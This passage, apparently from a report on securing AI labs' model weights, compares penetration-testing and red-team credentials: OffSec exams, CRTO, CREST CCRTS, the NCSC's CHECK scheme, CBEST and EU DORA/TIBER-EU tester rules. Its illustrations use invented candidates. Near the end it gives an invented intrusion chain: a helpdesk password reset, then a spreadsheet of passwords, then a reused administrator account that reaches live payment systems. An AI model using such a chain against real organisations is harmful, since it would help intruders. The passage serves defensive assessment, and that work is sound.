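Many testers hold certificates from OffSec, an American training company, instead of or as well as CREST's. The best known is the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP). SpecterOps' *Getting the Most Value Out of the OSCP* (2025), a guide by a consultant at an American security company, describes the examination as gruelling. Candidates have 23 hours and 45 minutes to attack six machines while an invigilator watches them by webcam. Three are separate targets that candidates must break into with no initial access. The other three form a small Windows network, which candidates try to take over starting from an ordinary user's account. Candidates earn points by capturing pieces of text from the machines and need 70 out of 100 to pass. They then have about another day to write a professional report.

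It would be a mistake to rank the OSCP above the CCRTS just because its candidates spend nearly eight times as long attacking machines. SpecterOps says the trade regards the OSCP as an entry-level certificate and that it barely covers evading defences or running the infrastructure that controls implants. Candidates have little need to avoid detection. Passing the OSCP shows persistence, a sound method and the ability to explain one's work in writing, which are useful in a penetration tester but only part of what a red team needs.

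OffSec's advanced certificates fill some of the gaps. The exam for its Experienced Penetration Tester certificate (OSEP) gives candidates nearly 48 hours to get through a larger network protected by antivirus and similar software, but not by human defenders. Candidates pass by reaching set objectives and documenting how they did it.

The exam for the Exploit Developer certificate (OSED) gives candidates the same amount of time, but instead of attacking a network, they must write working code that exploits flaws in Windows programs. They don't have to avoid detection. The exam for OffSec's most advanced exploit-development certificate, the Exploitation Expert (OSEE), lasts nearly 72 hours and uses better-protected software. Of all the certificates here, OSED and OSEE come closest to testing whether someone can find and exploit new weaknesses. They still fall short of that because the examiner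 has chosen a program known to have a usable flaw, while a researcher starting on a hardened product can't be sure there is one.

The Certified Red Team Operator (CRTO) is a closer match for the CCRTS. It goes with a course by Daniel Duggan, a former penetration tester and red teamer. His company, Zero-Point Security, became part of Fortra in 2026 (Duggan, 2026, *New Mouse in the House*). Fortra is the software firm that sells Cobalt Strike, the tool the course teaches. Candidates have 24 hours in a single sitting to work through a Windows network made up of several domains, according to robinx0's *My CRTO Exam Review*. The reviewer thinks the main difference from the OSCP is the emphasis on working through a managed network without getting caught.

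Both the CRTO and the CCRTS cover stealth and Cobalt Strike. The CRTO allows eight times as long as the CCRTS for the practical, but the CCRTS adds three hours of written work on law, scoping, risk and reporting. That written work is useful for a test of a lab's live systems, though it makes little difference to how far an attacker could get.

### A pass with 304 marks and a fail with 403

Suppose two testers, Reid and Okafor, sit the CCRTS in the same month. Both are invented, and so are their marks.

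| Component | Marks available | Cut score | Reid | Okafor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice test | 60 | 40 | 40 | 58 |
| Written scenario | 120 | 80 | 84 | 112 |
| Assault course | 180 | 120 | 120 | 174 |
| Tradecraft | 120 | 60 | 60 | 59 |
| Total | 480 | | 304 | 403 |
| Result | | | Pass | Fail |

Reid passes with 63% of the marks and Okafor fails with 84%, because candidates must reach four separate pass marks. CREST has a good reason for this rule, since it stops candidates from making up for poor tradecraft with an excellent essay. But it also means that the certificate doesn't show that its holder scored higher overall than someone who failed.

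Reid's 40 in the multiple-choice test may include some luck. Suppose there are 60 questions worth one mark each and wrong answers lose no marks, which is how CREST marks the CCRTM's multiple-choice test. Each question has five options, so someone who knows 35 answers and guesses blindly at the other 25 will on average guess five correctly and score 40. Reid could have known 58% of the answers and still had a slightly better than even chance of passing.

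A more serious problem is that a pass on the assault course can hide a complete failure at one stage. CREST doesn't publish how the 180 marks are divided, but suppose there are six stages worth 30 marks each. Reid could have scored 120 by getting full marks in four stages and none in the other two. If one of those two was getting data out of the network, Reid would hold a red-team certificate without having shown an ability to do the last step of stealing model weights. Someone else with 120 marks might have been moderately good at every stage.

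Tradecraft marking can be illustrated with a network that has twelve alarms, where a candidate loses ten marks for each alarm set off. Reid set off six, losing 60 marks, and passed. Okafor lost 61 marks under whatever finer rule CREST actually uses and failed, although the two were about equally easy to detect and Okafor got much further into the network.

Suppose Reid leads a test of an AI lab. The lab's defenders need to act on only one alarm, and they catch Reid on the second day. The lab can truthfully report that a CREST-certified red-team specialist tried to reach the weights and that its security staff stopped the attack, even though a quieter attacker might have got through.

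Okafor appears on the company's list without CCRTS, so a client who picks testers by their certifications may pass over the stronger attacker of the two. The written pass stays valid for 12 months, so Okafor only has to retake the practical.

The initials after Reid's name show none of this, but CREST sends candidates their score for each section of the practical, so Reid could share those scores with the lab.

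## Reading a CHECK credential: what the NCSC scheme requires

Reid couldn't join a CHECK team with the CCRTS alone. CHECK testers need a security clearance, a professional title and a pass in a different exam, and they work for a company that must let the NCSC see its reports. Most of the rules are in the Assured CHECK Scheme Standard, which the NCSC reviews every autumn for publication the following February. Version 1.1, from November 2024, appears to be the latest, but anyone relying on a detail should look for a newer one.

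### Who uses CHECK

The NCSC refers organisations outside the public sector and critical infrastructure to its general guidance on commissioning a penetration test. But Cradduck (2025) writes in *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* that public bodies must use CHECK for any system that handles information marked OFFICIAL, OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, SECRET or TOP SECRET, and that any other organisation may use it if it wants the same standard. OFFICIAL is the lowest classification and covers most routine government work, so this rule would require a CHECK test for nearly every government system. The NCSC's own page doesn't describe so broad a requirement, and Cradduck writes for Pen Test Partners, which sells these tests.

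An AI lab could therefore probably buy a CHECK test, but it might just as easily hire a company from the CHECK list to do an ordinary test, which the scheme's rules on staff, method and reporting would not cover. The quickest way to tell the two apart is to look for the scheme's logo, which a CHECK report must display.

### What a company must have

The NCSC opens applications from time to time and gives invited companies four weeks to apply, according to The Cyber Scheme's *Becoming a CHECK Provider*. A company needs at least one Team Leader and must submit two recent penetration test reports written by a proposed Team Leader. Membership is free. The sample reports are useful because they show the NCSC what the company gave real clients, whereas CREST's older application asked for a template. But the company presumably chooses which two to send.

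The company must also hold a current Cyber Essentials Plus certificate covering every system that stores or processes information about its customers' tests. For this government-backed certificate, an outside assessor checks basic defences, such as software updates and protection against malware. The requirement is sensible because a report on a lab's weaknesses would be useful to a thief. But Cyber Essentials Plus is meant to stop common attacks, and a hostile state that wanted to know how to break into an AI lab might find it easier to break into the testing company first.

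The NCSC wants particular people to be accountable for the service, and it divides the work into three roles:

- The *Service Owner* answers for the service as a whole. This person files an annual return with the NCSC, keeps staff records up to date, seeks feedback from customers and makes sure that contracts allow the NCSC to have a copy of the report.
- The *Technical Lead* answers for the quality of tests and reports and for the training of the testers. The NCSC normally expects an experienced penetration tester but doesn't insist on one.
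- A *Team Leader* oversees each test. One of them, the Primary Team Leader, is accountable for the job and must be available to the customer throughout.

A member company must also carry out CHECK tests regularly, so it can't join for the logo and then do other work.

### What the testers must have

| | Team Member | Team Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Professional title | Practitioner, by 31 March 2026 | Principal or Chartered, by 31 March 2025 |
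| Technical examination | CREST's CRT or the Cyber Scheme's CSTM | CREST's CCT INF or CCT APP, or the Cyber Scheme's CSTL |
| Clearance | SC or higher | SC or higher |
| Employment | Employee or subcontractor | Permanent employee |

SC stands for Security Check, a level of government vetting for people who need regular access to SECRET material. It shows that the government checked someone's background and found no reason to refuse access. It doesn't measure hacking ability, but it matters for a test of an AI lab because a foreign intelligence service would want one of its own people on the test team.

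The titles come from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. Until November 2024, the Standard required testers to pass an approved examination. Version 1.1 replaced the examination requirement with a title requirement, and CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing* warned that testers without a title by the deadline could no longer work in the scheme. One answer on that page says Team Members need a Principal title, but this contradicts the rest of the page and the Standard, which requires only a Practitioner title.

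Testers still need the examination. The UK Cyber Security Council's *UK CSC update on UK CSC Professional Registration and Re-Validation Requirements* (2025) requires title holders at Practitioner level and above to hold a valid technical certificate from CREST or the Cyber Scheme alongside their title, and to renew the certificate every three years. The Cyber Scheme says that the NCSC accepts its Cyber Scheme Team Member (CSTM) and Cyber Scheme Team Leader (CSTL) examinations as equivalents of the CREST examinations, with different formats but the same level of competence.

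Sources disagree about the renewal rule. Cradduck (2025), in *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*, says that testers who had a valid pass when they applied for their title are covered for three years, even if the pass expires sooner. The Council's statement is probably the better guide because the Council awards the titles, but Cradduck wrote five months later and still called renewals a grey area. Someone checking a tester's credentials should therefore ask for the examination date as well as the title.

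The examination also determines which jobs a Team Leader can run. CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)* says that the Primary Team Leader must be qualified in the discipline of the test (infrastructure or web applications). Someone who passed only the web examination can't be the Primary Team Leader for a test of a lab's internal network. None of the listed examinations is a red-team examination, so a Team Leader may never have been examined on avoiding detection.

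Finally, title holders must do 75 hours of professional development over three years. The Cyber Scheme's *CPD Policy* (2024) sets a minimum of 25 hours each year, from several sources. That is about half an hour a week, which is not much in such a fast-changing field. Under the Standard, Team Leaders should also attend at least two NCSC masterclasses or events a year.

### What the title adds to the examination

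The examinations test whether someone can find and exploit weaknesses, while the title is meant to show that they can also be trusted to run a job. Under the UK Cyber Security Council's *Standard of Professional Competence and Commitment* (2023), Principal and Chartered testers should know the relevant law, understand business risk, keep accurate records and be able to define the scope of a test of a large or complex system. A Principal tester should be comfortable presenting findings to a client's head of security, and a Chartered tester to its board.

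Testers must also judge how urgently to tell the client about a flaw. If a tester discovers that a former contractor's password still opens the storage system holding a lab's model weights, the lab needs a phone call right away. If the tester finds a web server that reveals its version number, that can wait for the final report. An examination can give marks for finding either flaw, but it doesn't show whether the tester would have reported the first one immediately.

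The Council lets candidates prove all this through the existing examinations or through attestation by an organisation that has signed up to a code of conduct or ethics. Candidates need thorough knowledge of at least 80% of the competences and lower but acceptable knowledge of the rest. The Cyber Scheme's *Completed application form* (2024), a model application for the Principal title, has the applicant describe past jobs under each competence, starting with a request for help from a government agency. Such accounts are useful, but they are self-reported.

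The Council wrote its 2023 standard on the assumption that interviewers would press applicants on the details. When CREST (2024) announced that it could award the titles, it said that most security testing applicants would no longer need an interview under its method. CREST says it piloted and rigorously assessed the method, but a title awarded without an interview is still weaker evidence of judgement than one awarded after detailed questioning.

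A CHECK title adds very little evidence of technical skill beyond the examinations. According to CREST, the NCSC treats the examinations as covering most of the technical requirements, which leaves only the non-technical requirements and an overall review.

The title probably does more for ethics. The UK Cyber Security Council (2023) issues guidance on codes of conduct and disciplinary procedures, which the bodies it licenses apply to title holders. Cradduck points out that this makes testers accountable to an independent body as well as to their employer, which could matter if an employer were reluctant to discipline its best tester.

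### A CHECK test from start to finish

Suppose a water company hires a CHECK company to test its office network and the servers that send instructions to its pumps. Under the NCSC's Standard, the two companies begin by agreeing on the systems to test, the threats to consider and the types of test. The water company is expected to hand over its network diagrams, security procedures and latest vulnerability assessment. At the scoping meeting, the managers responsible for the risks say what worries them, technical staff explain where the network ends, and the Team Leader works out which tests would give a full picture. They also agree on a realistic amount of time for the testing.

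If the water company doesn't want anyone to touch the pump servers, the testers must assess them in some other way, such as by comparing their software versions with lists of known flaws. If the customer asks for a test that the testers know won't help it understand its weaknesses, they must say so and suggest an alternative. If the customer goes ahead anyway, the testers must record their advice and the customer's decision in the report. This rule is especially useful to an outsider, because the report would show that a lab had insisted on an easy test against advice.

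The testers then plan attacks from several positions. As outsiders, they try to reach a machine and obtain login details for it. As insiders, they try to turn an ordinary account into a more powerful one and defeat the controls, including those that log and detect intrusions. From a machine on the network, they try to move to other machines and networks.

When testing infrastructure, testers must at least map the network, scan it, look for vulnerabilities and exploit them. They must then do some of what a real attacker would do next, such as keeping their access, moving through the network and taking data out. When testing web applications, they must repeat their tests as users with different privileges. They may use automated scanners, but a report that relies heavily on scanner output without interpreting it fails the Standard. Much of this overlaps with red-team work.

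After the test, the testers remove whatever they left on the system, as far as possible. A Team Leader who took part writes the report, and the Primary Team Leader signs it off. It opens with a summary for non-technical managers, followed by a rating and a recommended fix for each flaw. The report must also state which machines were in and out of scope, whether the testers looked at only a sample, how the boundaries changed during the test and what restrictions the customer imposed. Anyone judging the test should read these details before the findings.

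### Rules an intruder wouldn't follow

During scoping, the testers describe the tools they plan to use, so that the customer knows the tools are safe and come from trusted sources. If they want to add a tool during the test, they must discuss it with the customer first. A real intruder keeps their tools secret, and some of the best tools work only because defenders have never seen them.

The two sides must also stay in contact during the test so that both know which tests are under way. If an alarm goes off, the water company's staff can ring the testers and find out within minutes whether they caused it. This helps avoid shutting down a pump by accident, but the test then provides little evidence about whether staff would have noticed a real intruder or what they would have done next.

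The testers must look for "all obvious potential vulnerabilities" within the scope, which favours breadth over depth. Two testers with ten working days have about 150 hours between them. If the water company has 200 servers, that is 45 minutes for each, with no time left to write the report. The Standard allows testers to examine a suitable sample, and Cradduck puts the minimum at 10% for large networks. With 20 servers, they would have seven and a half hours for each. A good team will divide its time unevenly, since the greatest risks take priority under the Standard, but an intruder could spend six months on the one server that leads to the pumps.

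The word "obvious" also limits what the Standard requires. CHECK testers may search for a subtle flaw that nobody has found before, but they don't have to. The older NCSC guidelines described the work as using tools and techniques that an attacker could find in the public domain.

Testers may not take sensitive data off the customer's network unless it will form part of the report. A CHECK team that reached an AI lab's weights would therefore stop without copying them off the network. The team could send out a dummy file of the same size to see whether anyone noticed, but CHECK doesn't require this.

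These are reasonable rules for finding and fixing weaknesses, and the NCSC doesn't present CHECK as a way to imitate a covert attacker. In November 2026, it launched a separate scheme for that, Cyber Adversary Simulation (CyAS). Muncaster (2026), in *NCSC Launches Cyber Adversary Testing to Help Build Resilience*, reports that CyAS testers study the customer, devise their own plan of attack and choose suitable tools to reach agreed objectives. Chapman (2026), in *NCSC launches new CyAS scheme to bolster UK cyber resilience*, quotes Chris Ensor, an NCSC deputy director, describing it as "moving beyond traditional pen testing". The scheme has started in a basic form while the NCSC gauges demand and refines the method. If a lab says an "NCSC-assured" company red-teamed it, readers still need to know which of the two schemes the company belongs to.

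### What the NCSC does with the reports

The NCSC can regularly review the reports a company writes on real jobs, while CREST's examiners see a candidate for a few hours on a practice network. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) says that companies must submit every CHECK report on a system below SECRET through a secure portal. For systems at SECRET and above, the customer keeps the report and must show it to the NCSC on request.

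The NCSC samples the reports throughout the year to check whether companies still meet its standards, and the Technical Lead must act on any feedback. Its data scientists also look for weaknesses that recur across government and infrastructure, so that it can give better advice or commission work on a widespread problem. It anonymises the results and promises never to use reports to "name and shame" an organisation. Some customers are still uncomfortable with the arrangement, and an AI lab might well hesitate to give any government a list of its own weaknesses.

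Cradduck says the NCSC has increased the number and frequency of these reviews after finding that too many reports were still "tool output dumps", and that a Primary Team Leader whose reports fall short could lose CHECK status. With an examination alone, someone who passes and then becomes careless keeps the certificate until it expires.

But a report shows mainly what the testers found. If they overlooked a way into the pump servers, the report won't mention it, and a reviewer who has never seen the network will have trouble noticing. The NCSC used to address this partly by sending staff to selected tests, and its older guidelines said companies were supposed to give it five working days' notice of each job. The current Standard doesn't mention such visits. The NCSC also shares the results of its reviews only with the company, so a customer can't tell a company that impressed the reviewers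 from one that barely satisfied them.

### Trust, method and skill

CHECK provides better evidence about trustworthiness than about anything else. The NCSC requires clearances, checks whether a company or its officers have convictions for offences such as fraud or tax evasion, looks at the company's credit rating and may carry out further background checks. It says that these checks describe the company only on the day they are made, that a poor credit rating doesn't necessarily exclude a company, and that membership is not "a guarantee" that using the company is free of security risk. The NCSC doesn't sponsor every tester's clearance, and it tells customers to confirm for themselves that clearances are valid.

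The evidence about method is also fairly good, because the NCSC prescribes the method and samples the results. If a CHECK team finds nothing serious, that is some evidence that an OC2 attacker, one capable person with a few weeks, would struggle against the systems in scope, but little evidence that an attacker with a year and a hundred colleagues would.

CHECK is least informative about skill. Everyone on the team has passed at least an intermediate examination, and the Team Leader an advanced one. Some CHECK teams are surely much better than these examinations require, but the credential doesn't identify them.

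Even this minimum covers only common technology. The NCSC warns buyers that it has "not assessed any CHECK Company's ability to research and analyse" specialist technologies, such as industrial control systems and the small computers built into them. It advises buyers to verify any expertise a company claims in these technologies and to consider involving the manufacturer. The water company would need to do this for its pumps. An AI lab should probably do the same for the specialised chips that run its models and the software that manages them, since a tester can earn every credential in the scheme without having worked on either.

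## How financial regulators decide who may test a bank

Financial regulators set their own rules about whom a bank may hire for the red-team exercises they oversee, because these take place on the live systems that move customers' money, where a clumsy attack could stop wages from arriving. CHECK membership doesn't qualify a company to run such an exercise on a British bank. Britain relies mainly on examinations and accreditation, while the European Union relies mainly on experience, so a team that qualifies in London may not qualify in Frankfurt, or vice versa.

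### A CBEST test from start to finish

The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority run CBEST, which began in 2014. *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the 2024 edition of the Bank's guide for participants, says that the regulators can request a test as part of their regular supervision or after an incident, and that a bank can also volunteer.

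The bank appoints a control group, a handful of senior people who are the only staff allowed to know about the test. The group and the regulators agree on which services the testers should attack, which systems support those services, and what the testers should try to do once they get in. The bank then hires threat-intelligence providers, who study the bank from outside and write scenarios based on real attackers, and testing providers, who carry out those scenarios. The guide calls the testers' work a penetration test, though it is threat-led.

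| Phase | Indicative length | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 6 weeks | Forming the control group, agreeing the scope, hiring the providers |
| Threat intelligence | 10 weeks | Studying the bank and its likely attackers, writing scenarios |
| Penetration testing | 14 weeks | Final planning, the attack, assessing the defenders, review |
| Closure | 4 weeks | Agreeing a plan to fix the weaknesses, debriefing the providers |

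These estimates add up to 34 weeks, or about eight months, but the Bank finds the average project takes nine to twelve months. Procurement probably accounts for some of the difference, since the Bank warns that procurement times vary a good deal.

The 14 weeks of testing include planning at the start, and an assessment and a workshop at the end, so on this timetable the testers spend less than 14 weeks attacking the bank. The Bank sets no minimum length for the attack, though it tells banks to allow more time if the agreed scope needs it.

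The Bank acknowledges that real attackers may have months to prepare, can ignore the law, and may use methods that fall outside the test, such as physical attacks. At the review workshop, the testers should therefore say what else they could have achieved with more time and resources. An AI lab could ask its own testers for the same opinion in writing. Testers who ran out of ideas in the third week have produced a very different result from testers who expect they would have reached the model's weights with another two months, though a press release could describe both as a failed attack.

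### Getting onto the Bank's register

Both kinds of provider must have CBEST accreditation and belong to CREST, which publishes the register of approved companies. The Bank of England's guide isn't quite consistent about who accredits providers, since it describes a process that the Bank carries out but also calls CREST the accreditation body. The Bank reviewed CREST's codes of conduct and its process for accrediting companies, and added requirements for finance, so a CBEST provider has met a higher standard than an ordinary CREST member.

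To be accredited, a testing company must also employ people with the right certificates. The guide still uses the old names, CCSAM (now CCRTM) for managing attacks and CCSAS (now CCRTS) for carrying them out, so a recent team list may show the new names instead.

The Bank says the CCSAM is designed to show competence in penetration testing, project management and managing risks to working systems. The CCSAS shows that its holder is "very experienced in simulated attack techniques". The Bank says it has assessed the examinations and accepts them as evidence of skill, knowledge and competence. It also says that combining the two roles ensures "the highest standard of testing" in a safe, controlled environment.

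The Bank's description is too generous, at least for the current certificates. A three-hour practical can show that a candidate knows how to use an attack technique, but not that they have used it on many clients. The description suited the CCSAS better before 2024, when candidates had to pass CREST's advanced infrastructure examination first. Anyone who relies on the Bank's endorsement should ask which version of the examination the tester passed.

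The certified staff sign off all major activities and documents on the company's behalf. A CCSAM holder must also assess how well the bank's defenders detected and responded to the attack, and vouch for the scores. Unlike an ordinary company accreditation, this makes particular people responsible for the work. But certified staff may approve an attack plan that others carry out, and the guide doesn't require every tester to hold a certificate. It tells banks to alert the regulators if they suspect a provider of using "underqualified staff" for important work, but doesn't define exactly who counts as underqualified.

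The guide also requires the bank to tell CREST if a provider manipulates the test. The provider must tell the regulator if the bank leaves its most vulnerable systems out of scope, warns its security staff or presses for a flattering report. Testers whom an AI lab hires privately face the same temptations and may have nobody to report misconduct to.

Since 2024, a companion scheme called Simulated Targeted Attack & Response for the Finance Sector (STAR-FS) has extended threat-led testing to a wider range of financial firms. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic*, a summary of recent test results, encourages firms to adopt STAR-FS. A company that says it has tested financial firms under a regulator's framework could mean either CBEST or STAR-FS, so it is worth asking which.

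### Accreditation as protection against accidents

The Bank of England insists on accredited providers for a more modest reason. Its advice on managing risk describes their use as a way to "mitigate the risk of damage to important live systems".

Testing a bank's live systems can disrupt its services. Suppose a tester finds an old server that passes payment instructions between two parts of a bank. A published exploit would probably give the tester control of the server, but sometimes crashes it. On a practice network, the tester would try the exploit and restart the machine if it failed, but at the bank, a crash on the last working day of the month could delay thousands of salaries. A sensible team would look for another route, or ask the control group for permission to try the exploit at three in the morning with an engineer standing by.

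The written parts of the CREST examinations are directly relevant to this kind of judgement, so CBEST accreditation is fairly good evidence that a company can attack an important system without breaking it. An AI lab should want testers with this skill too, since a careless tester could corrupt a training run worth many millions of dollars.

The Bank's rules help make live testing safe enough to do, which was worth achieving, but a team can satisfy the Bank on safety and still be fairly ordinary at breaking in. A very cautious team might also avoid the routes that an attacker trying to steal model weights would take, because that attacker has little reason to care about a crashed server unless somebody notices.

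### The European Union asks about experience

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, usually called DORA, requires selected banks and other financial institutions to carry out a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. Article 27 of the act sets out what the testers need:

- They must be "of the highest suitability and reputability".
- They must have the technical and organisational ability to do the work, and specific expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming.
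- They must either hold certification from an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework.
- They must provide independent assurance, or an audit report, that they manage the risks of testing soundly and protect the client's confidential information.
- They must have professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

The third requirement is much weaker than its British counterpart because the word "or" lets a team satisfy it without any certification, by following a code of conduct. CREST membership would probably be enough. Certification from a British body may not count because Britain is no longer a member state, but CREST's code of conduct would seem to meet the alternative.

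DORA also lets some institutions use their own employees as testers, if the authority approves. These institutions must still hire outsiders for every third test. The euro area's significant banks, broadly those the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use outsiders.

Article 27 leaves a lot open, since almost any testing company could claim to be highly suitable. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) adds detail. Under its Article 7, testers must give the bank detailed CVs and copies of certifications that are appropriate "according to recognised market standards". The regulation doesn't name any certifications or specify how many of the team need one, but it is much more precise about experience.

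### The smallest lawful team

The Commission sets these minimums for a team of outside testers:

| Requirement | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Manager | 5 years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming |
| Other testers | 2 people, each with 2 years' experience in the same work |
| The team's record | 5 previous assignments between them |
| The company's record | 5 references from previous assignments |
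| Length of the active test | 12 weeks |

The smallest team a bank can normally hire therefore has three people with nine years of experience between them (5 + 2 + 2). If all three work full time for the shortest permitted test, which lasts 12 weeks, they put in 36 person-weeks.

The real figure could be lower, because the European Commission regulates how long the test lasts, not how many hours the testers work. If the manager works on the test one day a week and the two testers each spend half their time on it, 12 weeks of testing takes about 14 person-weeks. The 12-week minimum alone doesn't prevent this, though the financial authority must approve the testers' plan and could object that so little work wouldn't make an effective test. Anyone comparing two tests should therefore ask for the number of days worked as well as the start and end dates.

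The team also has to divide this time among at least three scenarios. With 36 person-weeks, that is 12 for each, although some of the work will overlap. Some of the time also goes to reporting, which the testers must do at least weekly to the bank's control group and the authority's test managers.

Even the full 36 person-weeks is small on RAND's scale. RAND's OC3 grade describes ten professionals working for several months, and they would put in 120 person-weeks over the same 12 weeks. OC4 describes a hundred people working for a year, or about 5,200 person-weeks, which is 144 times as much as the smallest European team would put in. Many real teams are surely larger than the minimum, but a company can truthfully say that its test met the European standard for major banks even if the test involved far less effort than a state would make.

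The experience requirements are also easier to meet than they look. The five assignments can relate to both penetration testing and red teaming, and the Commission doesn't say how many must be of each kind. A tester who usually does two-week website tests could finish five in ten weeks. The count in Article 7 doesn't rule out a team that has only tested websites. An authority would still have good grounds to object to such a team, because the Commission tells banks in the regulation's preamble to make sure that their testers can do red-team work "and not only penetration tests".

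Years of experience are only a rough guide to skill, since some people learn more in two years of difficult work than others do in ten years of easy work. The Commission partly addresses this by requiring the team to have broad knowledge, including exploit development, social engineering and physical penetration, and some understanding of the bank's business. It doesn't set a test for any of these, so the bank and the authority have to judge them from CVs, references and conversation.

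### The European Central Bank's advice to buyers

The Commission modelled its rules on TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming), a framework that European authorities already used for threat-led tests. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) repeats the minimum team requirements and advises banks on how to choose a good team.

It does not recommend particular certificates, because they differ between markets and come and go. Instead, it suggests questions to ask about any certificate. Did the candidate need education or experience to take the exam? Is the awarding body well established? Did candidates perform technical tasks in a lab or only answer multiple-choice questions? Does the certificate expire, and has the exam changed since the tester took it? Did anyone supervise the candidates, or could a colleague have helped them?

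These questions are useful for distinguishing common certificates. CREST's CPSA, for example, is multiple-choice, so it fails the question about technical tasks. The CCRTS does well on that question but less well on the one about prior education or experience.

The European Central Bank also lists techniques in which testers should hold rigorous certificates, including exploit development, custom malware, physical security and getting past modern monitoring software. None of the main red-team certificates covers all of these in a practical exam, so a team would need a mix of certificates, as the guidance recommends.

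Under the guidance, a bank "should not rely on qualifications and certifications alone". The guidance suggests asking which named people will do the work, what role each will have, and whether the company can demonstrate exploits or flaws it has found in similar environments. Other suggested questions are whether the company builds its own tools, has published newly discovered vulnerabilities, and can tailor its methods to avoid particular defensive products. The team's manager should be able to supply at least three references from threat-led tests, including one as manager or deputy, which is a much better check than counting assignments of any kind.

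These questions are optional, however. A bank may include them in its request for proposals or leave the company to answer them as a self-assessment, in which case the company is unlikely to rate its own research as mediocre.

The European Central Bank says that testers should aspire to tests in which they can "mimic a nation state actor", with advanced techniques and perseverance to match the bank's defences. Its guidance lets a team call on outside specialists, such as a programmer or an expert in a particular system, who need only pass a background check. This could make a small team considerably stronger. But the minimum requirement is three people with nine years of experience, which doesn't guarantee that a team will resemble a foreign intelligence service.

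### When a team misses a requirement

Article 7 of the European Commission's regulation allows a bank to hire testers who don't meet all the criteria "in exceptional circumstances", if it takes suitable measures to reduce the resulting risk and records them. The preamble adds that the bank should show that it couldn't find providers who met all the criteria. Suppose a bank runs its accounts on an old mainframe, and the only available team that understands the machine includes a tester with 18 months' experience instead of the required two years. The bank might document its search and have the manager supervise the junior tester whenever they work on the mainframe.

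The exception covers CVs and certificates, insurance, references and the make-up of the team. It doesn't cover the rules on cleaning up after the test or against deliberately disrupting important services. It also applies only to the Commission's own requirements, so a bank presumably can't use it to avoid Article 27 of DORA, which would still rule out an uninsured team.

A financial authority can reject a bank's choice of testers. Before signing a contract, the bank must send evidence about the testers to the test managers, the officials who oversee the test for the authority. If the authority thinks that the testers don't meet the requirements, or that the bank hasn't justified an exception, the bank may not hire them. An authority can also object on the basis of national security law. The European Central Bank advises banks to talk to the test manager early, to avoid discovering a problem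 after months of negotiation.

In Britain, the main decision comes before any particular test, when the Bank of England accredits companies. Banks then choose from the register of accredited companies. Accreditation is one of the minimum criteria for a test to count as CBEST, and the CBEST guide makes no exception for a highly skilled team that lacks it.

| | CBEST | European Union |
|---|---|---|
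| Main evidence | Accreditation and examinations | Years of experience, assignments and references |
| When the authority checks | When the company seeks accreditation | Before each contract |
| Certificates | CCSAM and CCSAS, under their old names | "Appropriate" ones, which the rules don't name |
| Minimum length of the attack | None | 12 weeks |
| Exceptions for testers | None in the guide | In exceptional circumstances, if the authority doesn't object |

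The European check has the advantage of looking at the people who will do the job. A company can't rely on the reputation of a tester who left last year, because the bank needs the replacement's CV. The British check gives the bank less to do and applies the same standard to every company, whereas two European authorities could reasonably disagree about the same team.

CBEST and the European rules can produce opposite results for Reid and Okafor, the two invented CCRTS candidates. Reid just passed the examination, while Okafor just failed despite getting much further into the network. Suppose Reid has worked in testing for 18 months and Okafor has done red-team work for six years. Only Reid can be one of the certified people a CBEST provider needs. Under the European rules, Okafor has enough experience to manage the team, but Reid has too little to be one of its three required members.

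The European rules make the better choice in this case, but not in every case. Someone who has spent six years testing websites, with a little red-team work, might meet the experience requirement for a European manager without ever having had to avoid detection. That person would probably fail the CCRTS practical. It would make sense to require both an examination and experience, because examinations screen out people who have years of experience but lack a particular skill, and experience requirements screen out people who do well in examinations but have done little real work.

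A bank that operates in both the UK and the EU may have to meet both sets of requirements. The Bank of England allows joint tests with foreign regulators, but they count as CBEST only if they meet its minimum criteria. The European Central Bank also sets minimum requirements for a TIBER-EU test, and warns that authorities outside the Union may ask for recognised accreditation and certification. A company that has led a joint test for both sets of regulators has therefore had its examinations and its experience checked, so such a test is one of the better items on its record.

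### What the testers found in 2025

The latest published results cover 13 CBEST assessments from 2025, which the Bank of England summarised in January 2026. The testers mostly exploited familiar weaknesses. Some institutions had unpatched or badly configured computers. Others had weak passwords, stored passwords where anyone on the network could read them, or gave accounts more permissions than their users needed. Some hadn't separated important systems from the rest of the network, and their monitoring missed early signs of an attack or data leaving. Staff fell for deceptive messages, and some helpdesks did little to check who was calling.

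A team could combine these. A tester might learn from a job advertisement which remote-access software a bank uses, then ring the helpdesk, pretend to be an employee who has forgotten their password, and have it reset. The employee's account opens a shared folder where somebody has left a spreadsheet of passwords. One of them belongs to an administrator whose account works on both the programmers' test machines and the live payments system, so the tester reaches the payments system without writing any code. The monitoring software records an unusual login, but nobody has set it to raise an alarm.

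This example is invented, but every weakness in it resembles one the Bank describes. The Bank counted 469 successful "tactics" across the assessments, an average of 36 per assessment. It doesn't say how many attempts failed or how many institutions had each weakness, so the figure is hard to use as a measure of attack or defence.

### How much skill that takes

Weaknesses like these seem to be within the ability of a competent commercial team, since none of them requires the testers to discover a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. The Bank of England says that highly capable state actors were among the attackers that testers most often imitated in 2025, and that such attackers use unknown flaws, custom malware and AI-driven automation. But the techniques it reports from the tests themselves are more ordinary, such as targeted emails, stolen passwords and standard tools for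 logging in to other machines remotely. Some are more technical, such as getting a trusted program to load malicious code, though red teams know that method well.

A company can therefore truthfully say that it has imitated state attackers against major banks, even if it used few of the abilities that set those attackers apart. For example, it may have based the scenario on a foreign intelligence service but got in using a password it found in a spreadsheet.

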